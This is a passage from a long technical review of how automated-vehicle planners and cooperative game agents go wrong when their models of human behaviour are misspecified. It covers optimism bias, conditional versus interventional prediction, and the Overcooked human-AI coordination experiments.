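Swamy and colleagues say that the merge was the right decision "at least according to the reward function we specified". That reward covered the car's own progress, avoiding collisions, keeping off the lane boundaries, staying on the road and not hitting the trucks. As described, it didn't include how hard the other driver had to brake or how alarming the merge was. The simulated human's penalty for closeness is a bell-shaped curve, so it has a maximum. If the car's penalty has the same form, enough extra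 progress can outweigh a near miss. Swamy and colleagues compared the planners by total reward and did not count close calls separately, so a higher score doesn't show that the merge was acceptable to anyone outside the car.

They also warn that in another environment, wrong predictions might combine particularly badly with a short horizon. They expect black-box models to do better than reward-based ones eventually, given data from the right situations. An engineer who relied on the two faults cancelling would also have trouble improving the car, because lengthening the horizon would leave the wrong predictions in place. In the tests by Fisac and colleagues, the upper level already gave the car a longer view, and adding the influence term led to a collision. The two simulations differ in many ways, so that comparison is only suggestive.

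The altered drivers are guesses about how people might differ from the model. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, built a version of the 2016 driver model with the same four features (speed, lane-keeping, staying on the road and avoiding collisions) and compared it with recordings of real highway traffic. In their first check, the model chose the same kind of manoeuvre as the human driver, such as changing lanes or following the car ahead, in only 40% of its predictions.

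Siebinga and colleagues checked manoeuvres separately because an average distance error can hide serious mistakes. A predicted path that hits a car in the next lane may be only a small sideways distance from the path the driver took. The 40% figure is a poor result for the model, but it doesn't translate directly into a rate of bad plans. Siebinga and colleagues did not work out the consequences for any particular planner. The merge ahead of the trucks also shows that a wrong prediction can still lead to a plan that scores well.

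### Planning for a range of drivers

A planner can consider many descriptions of a driver, rather than one, and learn which fits. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, tested this on a simulated freeway. The car had to get from the rightmost of four lanes to the leftmost within 1,000 metres. The surrounding drivers differed in eight settings, including preferred speed, following gap and politeness, which is how much they care about letting other vehicles accelerate. The car could observe positions and speeds but not these settings, so it kept thousands of guesses about them for each driver and gave more weight to those that matched the driver's latest movements.

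Sunberg and Kochenderfer counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or became unusually slow. A planner that assumed every driver was average reached the left lane often but caused many unsafe runs. Another planner assumed each driver's settings were redrawn at random at every moment, so it never learned about individual drivers. It could be very safe, but it never reached the left lane more than 80% of the time. The most thorough planner carried its uncertainty about each driver forward as it searched. Compared with those two, it typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half.

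A planner that needed less computation also learned about each driver, but then planned as if its average guess were certainly right. It usually did better than the two simplest planners but still sacrificed safety. Even with a reasonable estimate of a driver, a planner can go wrong if it ignores how uncertain that estimate is.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer then tested the planners with two kinds of wrong assumptions about drivers. In the first test, the assumptions were wrong about how drivers' settings were correlated, for example whether drivers who prefer high speeds also leave short gaps. Performance did not drop abruptly.

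The second test changed how widely drivers vary. The planners assumed following gaps of between 1 and 2 seconds. In the widest case, the real gaps ran from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and the ranges of the other driver parameters widened in the same way. Performance fell significantly as the true range became wider than the assumed one, even relative to a planner that knew every driver's parameters. This is likely because a planner that considers no gap below 1 second has to treat a driver who leaves half a second as one who leaves a full second. When the true range was narrower than assumed, the planners lost little. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore advise designers to assume more variety among drivers than they expect.

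Neither test covers the kind of misspecification that the aggressive driver represents. Every simulated driver followed the same two formulas, one for speed and one for lane changes, and only the settings were wrong. No setting produces a driver who races for the spot in front of the car. The formulas also prevent collisions, and Sunberg and Kochenderfer removed from the car's options any action that would lead to a crash. They name the driver model as the main weakness of their study.

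### Drivers who get used to the car

A model of a driver can also start out right and become wrong because the driver learns. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) had each participant meet an automated car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car planned in the same way as the 2016 planner, and its goals were to slow the human driver down and avoid a collision. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and not crashing.

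Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing whether to yield or pass. They passed significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first (Z = −5.798, p < .001). The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (p = .248), where people had rarely yielded from the start. Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. In all three settings, they got significantly further along the road in their final encounters than in their first. Those drivers had practised without the automated car until they reached expert-level scores, so better driving skill is unlikely to explain the whole change.

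The results support the claim that this kind of influence fades, at least in a game. The car's only purpose besides avoiding a crash was to hold people up, and they lost only points in a crash, so they had good reason to look for a way around the car. Drivers might resist less when a car merges once and drives on. Another study, in which 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone, gives weaker support. The drone had to back away for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .09).

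Unlike the errors in the earlier simulations, which were there before the car made its first move, this one was caused by the planner's own behaviour. The driver learned from each merge what the car would do next time, while the model kept predicting the response of someone meeting the car for the first time. Engineers who compare predicted with actual yielding would need to keep doing so after launch. Few people will meet one particular car 36 times, but cars in a fleet run the same software, so a commuter could meet the same behaviour every day.

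Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested a planner that estimates both the driver's current strategy, such as aggressive or defensive driving, and how the car's actions will change that strategy over time. Twenty people drove alongside this planner, the fixed-model planner, and a fixed-model planner with random variation added to its movements. They met each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. All three influenced drivers at first. Over repeated encounters, participants found ways around both fixed-model planners, while the adaptive one continued to slow them down or cross ahead of them. The adaptive planner also had fewer collisions than either of the others at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the planner with random variation.

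Participants found the adaptive car harder to predict. In the earlier study, Sagheb and colleagues had deliberately made their drone unpredictable. It sometimes gave way early and sometimes late, which left people unsure whether it was trying to avoid them, and it backed away less than the standard drone. Unpredictability is questionable in a car, since drivers avoid each other partly by anticipating what the other will do. The lower number of collisions at the intersection suggests that it doesn't necessarily lead to more crashes, but a simulator is a weak test of this.

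Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tried deterrence instead. When drivers bullied their virtual car, it chose the behaviour that punished them enough with the least loss to itself, and this discouraged the bullying. The method calculates that loss by assuming that the driver will respond as well as possible to the punishment, so it too depends on a model of how people react.

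## Treating other drivers' cooperation as the car's own choice

Most of the failures so far began with a wrong prediction about a driver, but a planner can also choose a bad merge when its model fits the recordings perfectly. This happens when the planner searches for the best outcome that could follow a merge and plans as if that outcome were certain. It also happens when the planner uses how often drivers yielded to other cars' merges as a measure of how often its own merge will make them yield. In both cases, the planner treats the other driver's cooperation as part of the car's own choice.

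### Searching for the luckiest outcome

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies planners built on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. These planners learn from a fixed set of recorded drives. Each drive becomes a sequence of situations, actions and rewards, and the network learns to predict what comes next. One such planner, Trajectory Transformer, generates many continuations and keeps those with the highest predicted total reward, or return. Another, Decision Transformer, takes a target return as input and picks the action most likely to lead to it.

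Their example needs no cars. One action earns +10 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 0. The other earns +6 or +4 with equal probability, for an average of 5. The second action is better on average and also in the worst case. A model trained on random choices learns all four outcomes and their probabilities correctly. But a search for the best predicted trajectory compares +10, +6, +4 and −10, and takes the action that can lead to +10. Decision Transformer makes the same choice if its target is 10, the highest return in the recordings, because only the first action ever earned 10:

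`P(first action | return = 10) = 1`.

That is true of the recordings, but the planner needs the average return after each action, and the first action earns 10 only half the time.

A predicted trajectory includes the car's actions and everyone else's, but the car controls only its own. On a road, the trajectory with the highest return is usually one in which the other drivers make room. With the payoffs from the earlier merge example, a search for the highest-return trajectory scores merging at the full 10 points whether drivers yield 95% of the time or 5%, as long as it generates one continuation in which the driver yields. The 2016 planner, which plans against the most likely response, is less extreme because it would stop merging once drivers were more likely to refuse than to yield.

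Every probability here is correct, unlike in the optimizer's curse. A flawless model would lead to the same choice, so engineers who tested only the model would find nothing to fix. Villaflor and colleagues cite a similar result in chess, where a game-playing program became catastrophically worse when its planning treated the opponent as an unknown part of the environment.

### A car ahead that brakes half the time

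To test this, Villaflor and colleagues simulated a car following another along a straight line. Half the time, the car ahead brakes hard at the last possible moment and stops just before the 70-metre mark. The other half, it speeds up to the maximum of 10 m/s and keeps going. The following car can't tell beforehand which will happen. It earns reward for the distance it covers in ten seconds and loses 100 for a crash, about as much as it could earn by driving at top speed throughout.

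The training data contained about 100,000 time steps from controllers that ranged from timid to so aggressive that they sometimes crashed. Each method below had three training runs, with 100 trials per run.

| Method | Success rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, aiming for the highest recorded return | 50.0% | 28.5 |
| Decision Transformer, aiming for the best controller's average return | 100% | 68.9 |
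| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 100% | 73.4 |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 100% | 58.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer, aggressive search | 91.7% | 67.3 |
| Imitation of the recorded driving | 100% | 58.0 |
| Separated max-min planner | 100% | 78.5 |
| Best controller in the recordings | 100% | 78.6 |

With the highest recorded return as its target, Decision Transformer crashed every time the car ahead braked. The aggressive search crashed in about 8% of all trials, or roughly one in six trials where the car ahead braked. The default search never crashed, but its average return was well below that of the aggressive search. A team that compared only average returns would therefore have preferred the aggressive search.

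The max-min planner is the remedy that Villaflor and colleagues propose. It uses two separate models, one that generates ways for the car to drive and another that generates ways for the surrounding traffic to behave. Each has at most 16 settings, which makes up to 256 combinations. If `R_ij` is the predicted return when the car drives in way `i` and the traffic behaves in way `j`, the planner chooses

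`i* = the i that maximizes (the smallest R_ij over all j)`.

In the example with two actions, the smallest returns are −10 and +4, so the planner takes the second action. On the road, it replans after every step, which lets it speed up once the car ahead has done so. Each setting applies to the whole planning horizon, so the number of combinations stays the same however long the horizon is.

The planner almost matched the best controller in the recordings, and nobody had to pick a target return. But the test was easy for a worst-case method, because the car ahead had only two behaviours and both were common in the data. If the traffic model never generates a braking car, the worst case can't include one. The method also ignores how likely the worst case is, so it would choose a certain return of 1 over a 99% chance of 10 and a 1% chance of 0.

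### Longer drives in simulated towns

The advantage was smaller in CARLA, a driving simulator with traffic lights and other vehicles. Villaflor and colleagues trained each method on recordings from one town and tested it on 25 routes in another. The max-min planner completed 96.3% of its runs, compared with 92.0% for Decision Transformer aiming for the highest return and 89.0% for Trajectory Transformer. Plain imitation reached 95.3%, and Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target reached 96.0%. Results varied too much between training runs to distinguish these last two from the max-min planner.

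The best learned method was implicit Q-learning, which completed 99.0% of its runs and drove faster. It learns cautious estimates of the return from each action and does not search through predicted futures. Villaflor and colleagues consider its strengths largely separate from the problem they address, and suggest combining it with their own method.

In a second CARLA test, which included lane changes and highway driving, the hand-tuned Decision Transformer had the highest overall score of the learned methods at 70.4, followed by the max-min planner at 68.5 and implicit Q-learning at 66.5. The best target for Decision Transformer seemed arbitrary, and somebody had to find it by trying different values, an advantage the method would lack in a real deployment.

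The collision figures from this second test fit the optimism explanation less well. Trajectory Transformer had 3.2 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.9 for the max-min planner. But Decision Transformer had only 1.7 when it was set to aim for the highest return, although that figure varied widely between training runs. The autopilot that produced the recordings had 1.4, so none of these systems was close to safe enough for the road. The braking test is good evidence that optimistic search causes crashes, but in the towns it was one influence among several, and Villaflor and colleagues say only that they suspect it explains the weaker results.

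### Merges that happen because a driver is yielding

A planner can avoid this mistake by averaging over the other drivers' possible responses. Its decisions then depend on the probabilities used in that average, and probabilities estimated from recordings may not measure what the planner needs.

Suppose half of the drivers at a junction intend to yield and half don't, and merging in front of them doesn't change their minds. The human drivers in the recordings are good at telling them apart, perhaps from a wave or a gap that starts to open. They merge 95% of the time in front of those who intend to yield and 5% of the time in front of the rest. Over 1,000 encounters, the recordings contain:

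| | Recorded car merges | Recorded car waits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 drivers who intend to yield | 475 | 25 |
| 500 drivers who do not | 25 | 475 |

In 475 of the 500 merges, the other driver yielded, so P(yield | merge) is 0.95. If an automated car merges in front of everyone, only half of them will yield, so P(yield | do(merge)) is 0.5. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that something makes the merge happen regardless of what led the recorded drivers to merge.

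The figure of 0.95 is a conditional prediction, which describes what others usually do in recorded data when a car follows a given path. The figure of 0.5 is an interventional prediction, which describes what they would do if the car were made to follow that path. Both average over the driver's intention but give the intentions different weights:

`P(yield | merge) = sum over intentions of P(yield | merge, intention) × P(intention | merge)`

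`P(yield | do(merge)) = sum over intentions of P(yield | merge, intention) × P(intention)`.

The first formula uses the mix of intentions among drivers that someone chose to merge in front of, and the second uses the mix among all drivers.

With the earlier stakes, a predicted yielding probability of 0.95 is high enough for the planner to merge. The expected gain is 4.5 points per merge, but the car loses 45 on average. Grouping the model's predictions by size would have exposed the noisy estimates in the earlier worked example. Here it reveals no error, because drivers did yield in 95% of the recorded merges and the error appears only in the car's own merges.

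The two probabilities would agree if the model's input included the wave or the opening gap, because the decision to merge would then reveal nothing further about the driver. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that the recorded action must carry no information about the world beyond the history in the model's input. Human drivers notice much that recordings of positions and speeds leave out, so recorded human driving will often fail this condition.

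### Reacting to a plan before seeing it

A common way of training prediction models is another source of false confidence. Researchers give a network the path one vehicle took over the next several seconds and train it to predict the paths of nearby vehicles. A planner can then replace the recorded path with one it is considering. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) argues that this is risky because the model behaves as if the other drivers knew the whole path in advance. The 2016 planner made a similar assumption by design, whereas these models learn it from data.

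Tang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is moving at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. The car that would arrive sooner has the right of way, so the robot car should normally yield. Instead, it plans to accelerate hard to 10 m/s.

They first calculated how the human's car moves, given that the robot car follows this path in ordinary simulated traffic. In this calculation, the human always yields and the cars never collide. They then made the robot car carry out the plan in repeated simulations. Sometimes the human did not yield, and when they did, they began to slow much later than predicted. This is probably because a car in this traffic seldom accelerates towards the crossing unless the other car has already slowed. The conditional calculation therefore counts the robot car's acceleration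 as evidence that the human has slowed.

Real drivers can respond to what a car has already done and to what they guess it will do next from its position, speed or indicator, but not to a movement four seconds away that it has given no sign of. So if a planner changes only the last part of the car's path, an interventional prediction of what other drivers will do in the first two seconds should stay the same.

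This gives a test that needs only recordings. Tang and colleagues applied it to Trajectron++, an established prediction model, using the nuScenes collection of recorded city driving. They divided the car's six-second path into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the predictions for the first two seconds. They used the Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding one part over every combination of the other parts. They replaced missing parts with paths from a model that had not seen the car's true future.

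The second and third parts of the car's path should have contributed nothing, but by average distance error they contributed 0.0049 and 0.0044, compared with 0.0148 for the first part. The model was therefore using movements the other drivers could not yet have seen to predict what those drivers would do. Individual cases varied far more than these averages. Tang and colleagues traced the leak to a route in the network that condensed the whole path into one summary and used it at every time step. Blocking that route reduced the contributions of the later parts to 0.0000.

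They also compared the accuracy of the two versions with that of a model given no information about the car's future. The distance error is that of the closest of six predicted paths. The likelihood error is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to what happened.

| Model | Distance error | Likelihood error |
|---|---|---|
| Does not see the car's path | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Sees the car's path, leak open | 1.61 | 1.61 |
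| Sees the car's path, leak blocked | 1.61 | 1.77 |

Blocking the leak did not change the distance error but removed about two thirds of the improvement in likelihood. A benchmark based on likelihood would rank the leaking model first. Tang and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to include only models whose Shapley values for the later parts are close to zero.

Passing this test would not fix the junction example, where the drivers decide before anyone merges. A model that uses only the car's past motion still learns that a car that has started to merge usually has a willing driver behind it, and it still predicts 0.95. Tang and colleagues call independence from the car's future "only the basic requirement" for a good model. They did not use either version of Trajectron++ to drive a car, and they say the consequences are hard to measure without doing so.

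### The car's own action as evidence

The same mistake can occur whenever a model trained on someone else's choices begins to make its own. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion, where a model treats its own action as evidence about the world. In their example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert, without being told where the prize was, learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with probability 1, although the true probability is 1/2.

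The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, so it carried information that the model's choice lacks. The correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions and to learn only from what happens after them.

The error can grow as a car edges into a lane. In a hypothetical case, human drivers edge forward in a given second 60% of the time when the driver behind intends to yield and 20% of the time when the driver does not. An automated car starts with a probability of 0.5 that the driver behind will yield. If the car counts its own edging as evidence, each second of edging triples the odds. The probability rises to 0.75, then 0.90, then 0.96, which is above the car's threshold for merging. The correct estimate is still 0.5, because nothing in the other driver's movements has indicated whether they will yield.

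Ortega and colleagues found this kind of lock-in in a simulated choice among five options, one of which paid off more often. They ran each version of a model of an expert three times, for 20 rounds per run. The version that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong option in two runs, while the version that treated its choices as interventions reached the best option in all three. So few runs can only illustrate the effect, but the formulas lead to the same conclusion.

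This account also applies to Decision Transformer. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a desired result and conditioning on it is itself an action, and can give the model false information about what it can't see. In the braking test, the highest returns occurred only when the car ahead sped up. Conditioning on such a return therefore assumes that the car ahead will speed up, just as conditioning on a merge assumes that the driver behind is willing to yield.

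More recordings of experts do not solve the problem, even if they contain every possible sequence of events, because the experts in all of them acted on facts hidden from the model. One solution is for an expert who knows those facts to indicate, during training, what they would have done in the situations the model gets into. Otherwise the designers must make assumptions about what the experts knew. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem is negligible when the model's observations reveal most of the hidden information. It may therefore be slight in ordinary traffic and serious in an ambiguous merge.

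### Other drivers do respond

A planner should still consider its own plan when it predicts what others will do. If a car moves into a lane, the driver behind usually has to slow down. A passive prediction, which leaves out the car's plan, has to average over everything the car might do.

Waymo researchers helped make the strongest case for conditional prediction. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 19 million recorded scenes, usually giving it the future path of one randomly chosen vehicle. Over more than eight million pairs of vehicles, adding one vehicle's path lowered the average error in predicting the other from 3.486 to 3.142, or about 10%. In one scene, a vehicle yields to another that is turning. The model predicted this when given the turning vehicle's path, but otherwise gave a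 high probability to the first vehicle continuing across the intersection.

A 10% improvement over so many pairs is a real gain in accuracy, but it reflects both influence and coincidence. Tolstaya and colleagues show two cars slowing side by side for a traffic light. Each car's path helps to predict the other's, although neither driver is reacting to the other, and they acknowledge that the model can't distinguish this from influence. Their score for how strongly two vehicles interact is the same in both directions, so it can't show which one is influencing the other. They suggest trusting the model's prediction only after checking that drivers would be likely to take the planned path. This would screen out strange manoeuvres, but it would not help at the junction, where merging is ordinary.

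A later Waymo model, *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), lets us estimate how much of the gain depends on knowing the future. It predicts several road users together in half-second steps, with each one responding only to what the others have already done. Fixing one road user's path and predicting another's raised the accuracy score by 3.7% compared with ignoring the fixed path. Revealing the entire future path from the start instead raised it by 8.2%.

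Seff and colleagues write that the extra improvement comes largely from predictions that would be "nonsensical" as reactions. They describe an automated car stopped behind another vehicle. In recordings, the rear car moves forward when the front one does, so a model given the rear car's future path predicts that the front vehicle will move too. A plan to drive into the space the front vehicle occupies then looks safe. But the front driver has no reason to move, and the automated car would hit the vehicle.

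Respecting the order of events thus removed more than half of the improvement. The remaining 3.7% may include real influence, but Seff and colleagues do not claim that the model captures cause and effect, because hidden common causes can still affect it.

Suppose that, in the junction example, merging also persuades 40% of the drivers who did not intend to yield. The true chance that a driver yields to the automated car is then 0.70. Conditional prediction gives 0.97, and passive prediction gives 0.51 because it averages over recorded encounters in which the car often waited. With the earlier stakes, the car merges at a loss if it uses the conditional model and correctly waits if it uses the passive one. If merging persuaded 90% of those drivers instead, the true chance would be 0.95 and merging would be worthwhile, but the passive model would predict about 0.52 and the car would still wait.

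Both kinds of prediction can therefore lead to bad decisions. The conditional model's mistakes are worse here because they end in a collision rather than a delay. But passive prediction isn't always cautious, because it also misses drivers who would speed up to close the gap.

In *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction*, Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues (2020) credit conditional models with great success in interactive planning, but warn that such models may treat correlation as causation when they learn from recordings. As precautions, they mention gathering data that separates correlation from causation and running a simpler safety controller underneath the planner.

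### World models in 2026

The same question arises with driving world models, which generate video of what a car's camera would show after a given action. A planner can compare the videos for several candidate paths. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that recordings contain outcomes only for the actions that someone took. Accepting an action as input doesn't ensure that a model can predict how the world would respond to an action nobody took. *Do-JEPA* (2026) adds that a model can fit its recordings by attributing outcomes to the wrong cause, and that its prediction error won't reveal this.

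Some of these models predict safe outcomes too often. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that two existing models, Vista and GEM, often generated futures without a crash when given dashcam footage from just before real crashes. Their training data came from ordinary driving, where people almost always resolve dangerous situations in time, so the models had learned to predict that such situations end safely.

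The proposed remedy is to train on crash videos as well. Together with calmer clips from the same source, they made up about half of the new model's training data. In 200 test scenes where only one of two candidate paths succeeded, the new model picked the better path more reliably than Vista. Training on crashes lets the planner consider bad outcomes, but it doesn't establish how often a particular action leads to them. Ma and colleagues warn that adding rare events to the training data distorts the probabilities, which engineers then have to correct. As described, the method also scores only one generated future per candidate path. If that future is a lucky one, the planner can repeat the mistake of the trajectory search.

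A world model can also fail in the opposite way, by continuing the motion it has just observed and treating the car's action as optional, as *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) describes. A planner using such a model gets nearly the same prediction whatever the car does, much like the black-box planner that never learned to merge in front. *ReactDrive* (2026) argues that realistic video is not enough and that a world model must learn how surrounding road users react to the car.

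Zhang and colleagues distinguish interventional prediction from a counterfactual, which is what would have happened in a particular recorded episode if the car had acted differently. Cruise's conclusion that its updated software would have avoided the 2022 crash is a counterfactual claim. The researchers replayed the same traffic in CARLA, changed what the car did, and compared the result with the predictions of two world models. In one case, another car came out of a side street in the recording and would have done so whatever the first car did. The prediction left it out because the model had seen only the footage from before it appeared. Giving the model the later footage recovered much of what was missing. The test covers only about a second after the change, and the other road users follow fixed paths, so it doesn't measure how drivers respond to the car.

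Researchers have started to define when recorded data can be used to predict the effects of a planner's own actions. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, derives conditions under which conditional and interventional predictions agree. It also separates cases where the model's observations are merely incomplete from cases where something hidden influenced the recorded action. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) uses predicted futures to help choose a driving action but does not claim that they are causal counterfactuals.

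Recordings of human drivers often omit a wave or glance that influenced the choice to merge. An automated car's own records can avoid this problem if the planner chose each merge using only inputs that the car stored. Engineers can then compare merges and waits that followed similar inputs, provided the planner sometimes did each. The comparison is unreliable where a safety driver took over after noticing something the sensors missed, and it provides no information about merges the planner never tries.

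## A cooking game in which agents trained against a model of human players met real ones

An engineer who rejects a flawed model of human response still has to assume something about what people will do, often that they will act as skilfully as the machine. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared agents trained on that assumption with agents trained against a model of human players. They tested both in a cooperative cooking game, first with simulated partners and then with 60 people.

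They chose a cooperative game because overestimating the other player does little harm in a competitive one. In their competitive example, the machine makes a move that would earn it 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the human replies badly and the machine gets 7. In the cooperative version, the machine makes a move that would lead to 8 points if the human replied well, but the human doesn't and both get 1, the worst possible result. Merging in traffic is like the cooperative version when it relies on another driver yielding.

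### The kitchens and the score

The game is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. At each step, a chef can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

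There are five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the chefs easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, one chef is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup. Coordination Ring is a loop, where chefs going opposite ways block each other. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, players do better if they pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it, but they may not think of this.

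### Who the agents practised with

The first kind of agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. It learned through self-play, practising with copies of itself, so it got used to a partner with its own skill and habits. Carroll and colleagues also trained a population of three agents with one another, repeatedly replacing the worst with an altered copy of the best.

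Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another agent, which controlled one chef while a model of human players controlled the other. They built the model by behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. The optimization happens in training, so the finished agent doesn't search for plans as it plays. It can still exploit the model's errors, since training favours any behaviour that scores well with the model, including behaviour that would fail with a person.

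Two other agents planned their moves. One calculated the best joint plan for both chefs, took the first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. The other planned as if its partner were the imitation model.

### Why there were two human models

Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 usable recordings of human pairs for each kitchen. They randomly split these into two groups and trained a separate imitation model on each. They used one model as the training partner and kept the other for testing.

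If the agents had been trained and tested against the same model of human players, an agent could have scored well by relying on that model's peculiarities. For example, a model trained on a few recordings might always step aside at one corner. An agent could learn to walk straight through that corner, and testing would not reveal that people don't step aside there. A model trained on other recordings is less likely to have the same quirk.

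This separation can't reveal errors that the two models share. Carroll and colleagues built both models with the same method and from the same pool of players. Neither model learned from the weakest teams, because they had discarded recordings of pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could achieve alone. They acknowledge that the training model was probably closer to the test model than to a real person.

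### Scores with the held-out model

The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with partners like themselves, but with the held-out human model they struggled even to match the score of the imitation model playing as an agent. The agent trained against the imitation model did better than both. Its score was closer to that of a "gold standard" agent trained with the held-out model itself, and Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to inaccuracy in the imitation model.

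Carroll and colleagues could run the planning agents in only two kitchens, and the results were less encouraging. The joint planner's score fell sharply when it was paired with the held-out model, largely because it planned for a partner that moves efficiently, and human play is much slower. Planning with the correct human model prevented this drop. But when the planner used the training model and was paired with the held-out one, the two chefs often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. To save computation, Carroll and colleagues had made every player always take its most likely action, so there was no random variation to break a loop. The failure therefore comes partly from the setup, but it shows that a small mismatch between two human models can ruin a planner's results.

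### Sixty people

The 60 participants, recruited online, each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent, trained by self-play, in a population, or against the imitation model. Carroll and colleagues plotted average scores over 400 steps, with standard errors across participants. The agent trained against the imitation model scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two.

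| Kitchen | Result for the agent trained against the imitation model | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Beat the other agents and human pairs | Good human model, successful training |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Beat the other agents and human pairs from one starting position, but not from the other | Good human model, but in the weaker position the agent learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner |
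| Coordination Ring | Beat the other agents and human pairs | Good human model, successful training |
| Forced Coordination | Less successful | Very poor human model |
| Counter Circuit | Less successful | Very poor human model |

Across all kitchens, the type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The agent trained against the imitation model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

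This evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-values. The 224 degrees of freedom come from counting games, but each person played several, which are not independent of one another. Carroll and colleagues also removed 41 games. Some were broken, and in others participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. When they included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play was no longer significant (p = .06). They report p < .01 for the overall effect in that analysis, but their F(2,250) = 4.10 corresponds to a p-value of about .018.

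The advantage was also smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept trying to carry soup through one corner even when somebody was standing there, and participants learned to keep out of the way. The held-out model couldn't learn this, so the simulation exaggerated how much the agent's rigidity hurt performance. The imitation model didn't adapt either, so an agent trained against it couldn't learn that people would.

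### Which failures came from the human model

The self-play agent failed because it relied on its own habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used only the top pot, so it stood waiting for soup there while its human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, it usually worked only if both chefs went around in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The agent trained against the imitation model used both pots and often followed the route the person chose.

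Carroll and colleagues attribute that agent's weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to errors in the imitation model. The model played much worse than an average person in those layouts, so the agent had learned to work with a partner unlike the people it played with. A mismatch between the two models also caused the loops in the planning experiment.

Carroll and colleagues blame the weak position in Asymmetric Advantages on the reinforcement learning rather than the human model. In most kitchens, an agent that practised with a competent human model from the start let the model earn all the points and never learned to play well. They got around this by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the human model, but this apparently didn't work well enough in that position.

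The paper warns that imitation models are "prone to distributional shift that reinforcement learning will exploit". It suggests recording people as they play with the current agent, then retraining the human model on those games.

### A flawed model compared with an ideal partner

The results suggest that an agent can exploit errors in its human model and still do better than one trained for an ideal partner. As an invented example, suppose an agent can choose between an elaborate relay that needs its partner to do exactly the right thing, a simple division of work, and cooking alone. If the partner doesn't cooperate, either shared plan earns 1 point.

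| Plan | Points if the partner cooperates | Value with an ideal partner | Value under the imitation model | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 8 | 8 | 3.1 (30% cooperate) | 2.4 (20% cooperate) |
| Division of work | 6 | 6 | 5.0 (80% cooperate) | 4.0 (60% cooperate) |
| Cooking alone | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that assumes an ideal partner picks the relay and averages 2.4 points. The imitation model overestimates the scores of both shared plans, so an agent using it chooses to divide the work. This is model exploitation, because the agent gets 4.0 points instead of the predicted 5.0 and would have done better alone. But it still scores 1.6 points more than it would with the relay, because the model correctly predicts that the relay usually fails.

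The advantage isn't guaranteed. If the imitation model had estimated cooperation in the relay at 60%, the relay's value would have been 5.2 and both agents would have chosen it. In the planning experiment, a flawed human model didn't help. A cautious default, such as cooking alone, can also beat both approaches. On the road, that default is often to wait.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The imitation model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so practising with it might simply prepare an agent for more situations, whether or not the model resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training was supposed to have the same effect and didn't help. But their population had only three agents, so it was a weak test of this explanation.

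### More varied partners

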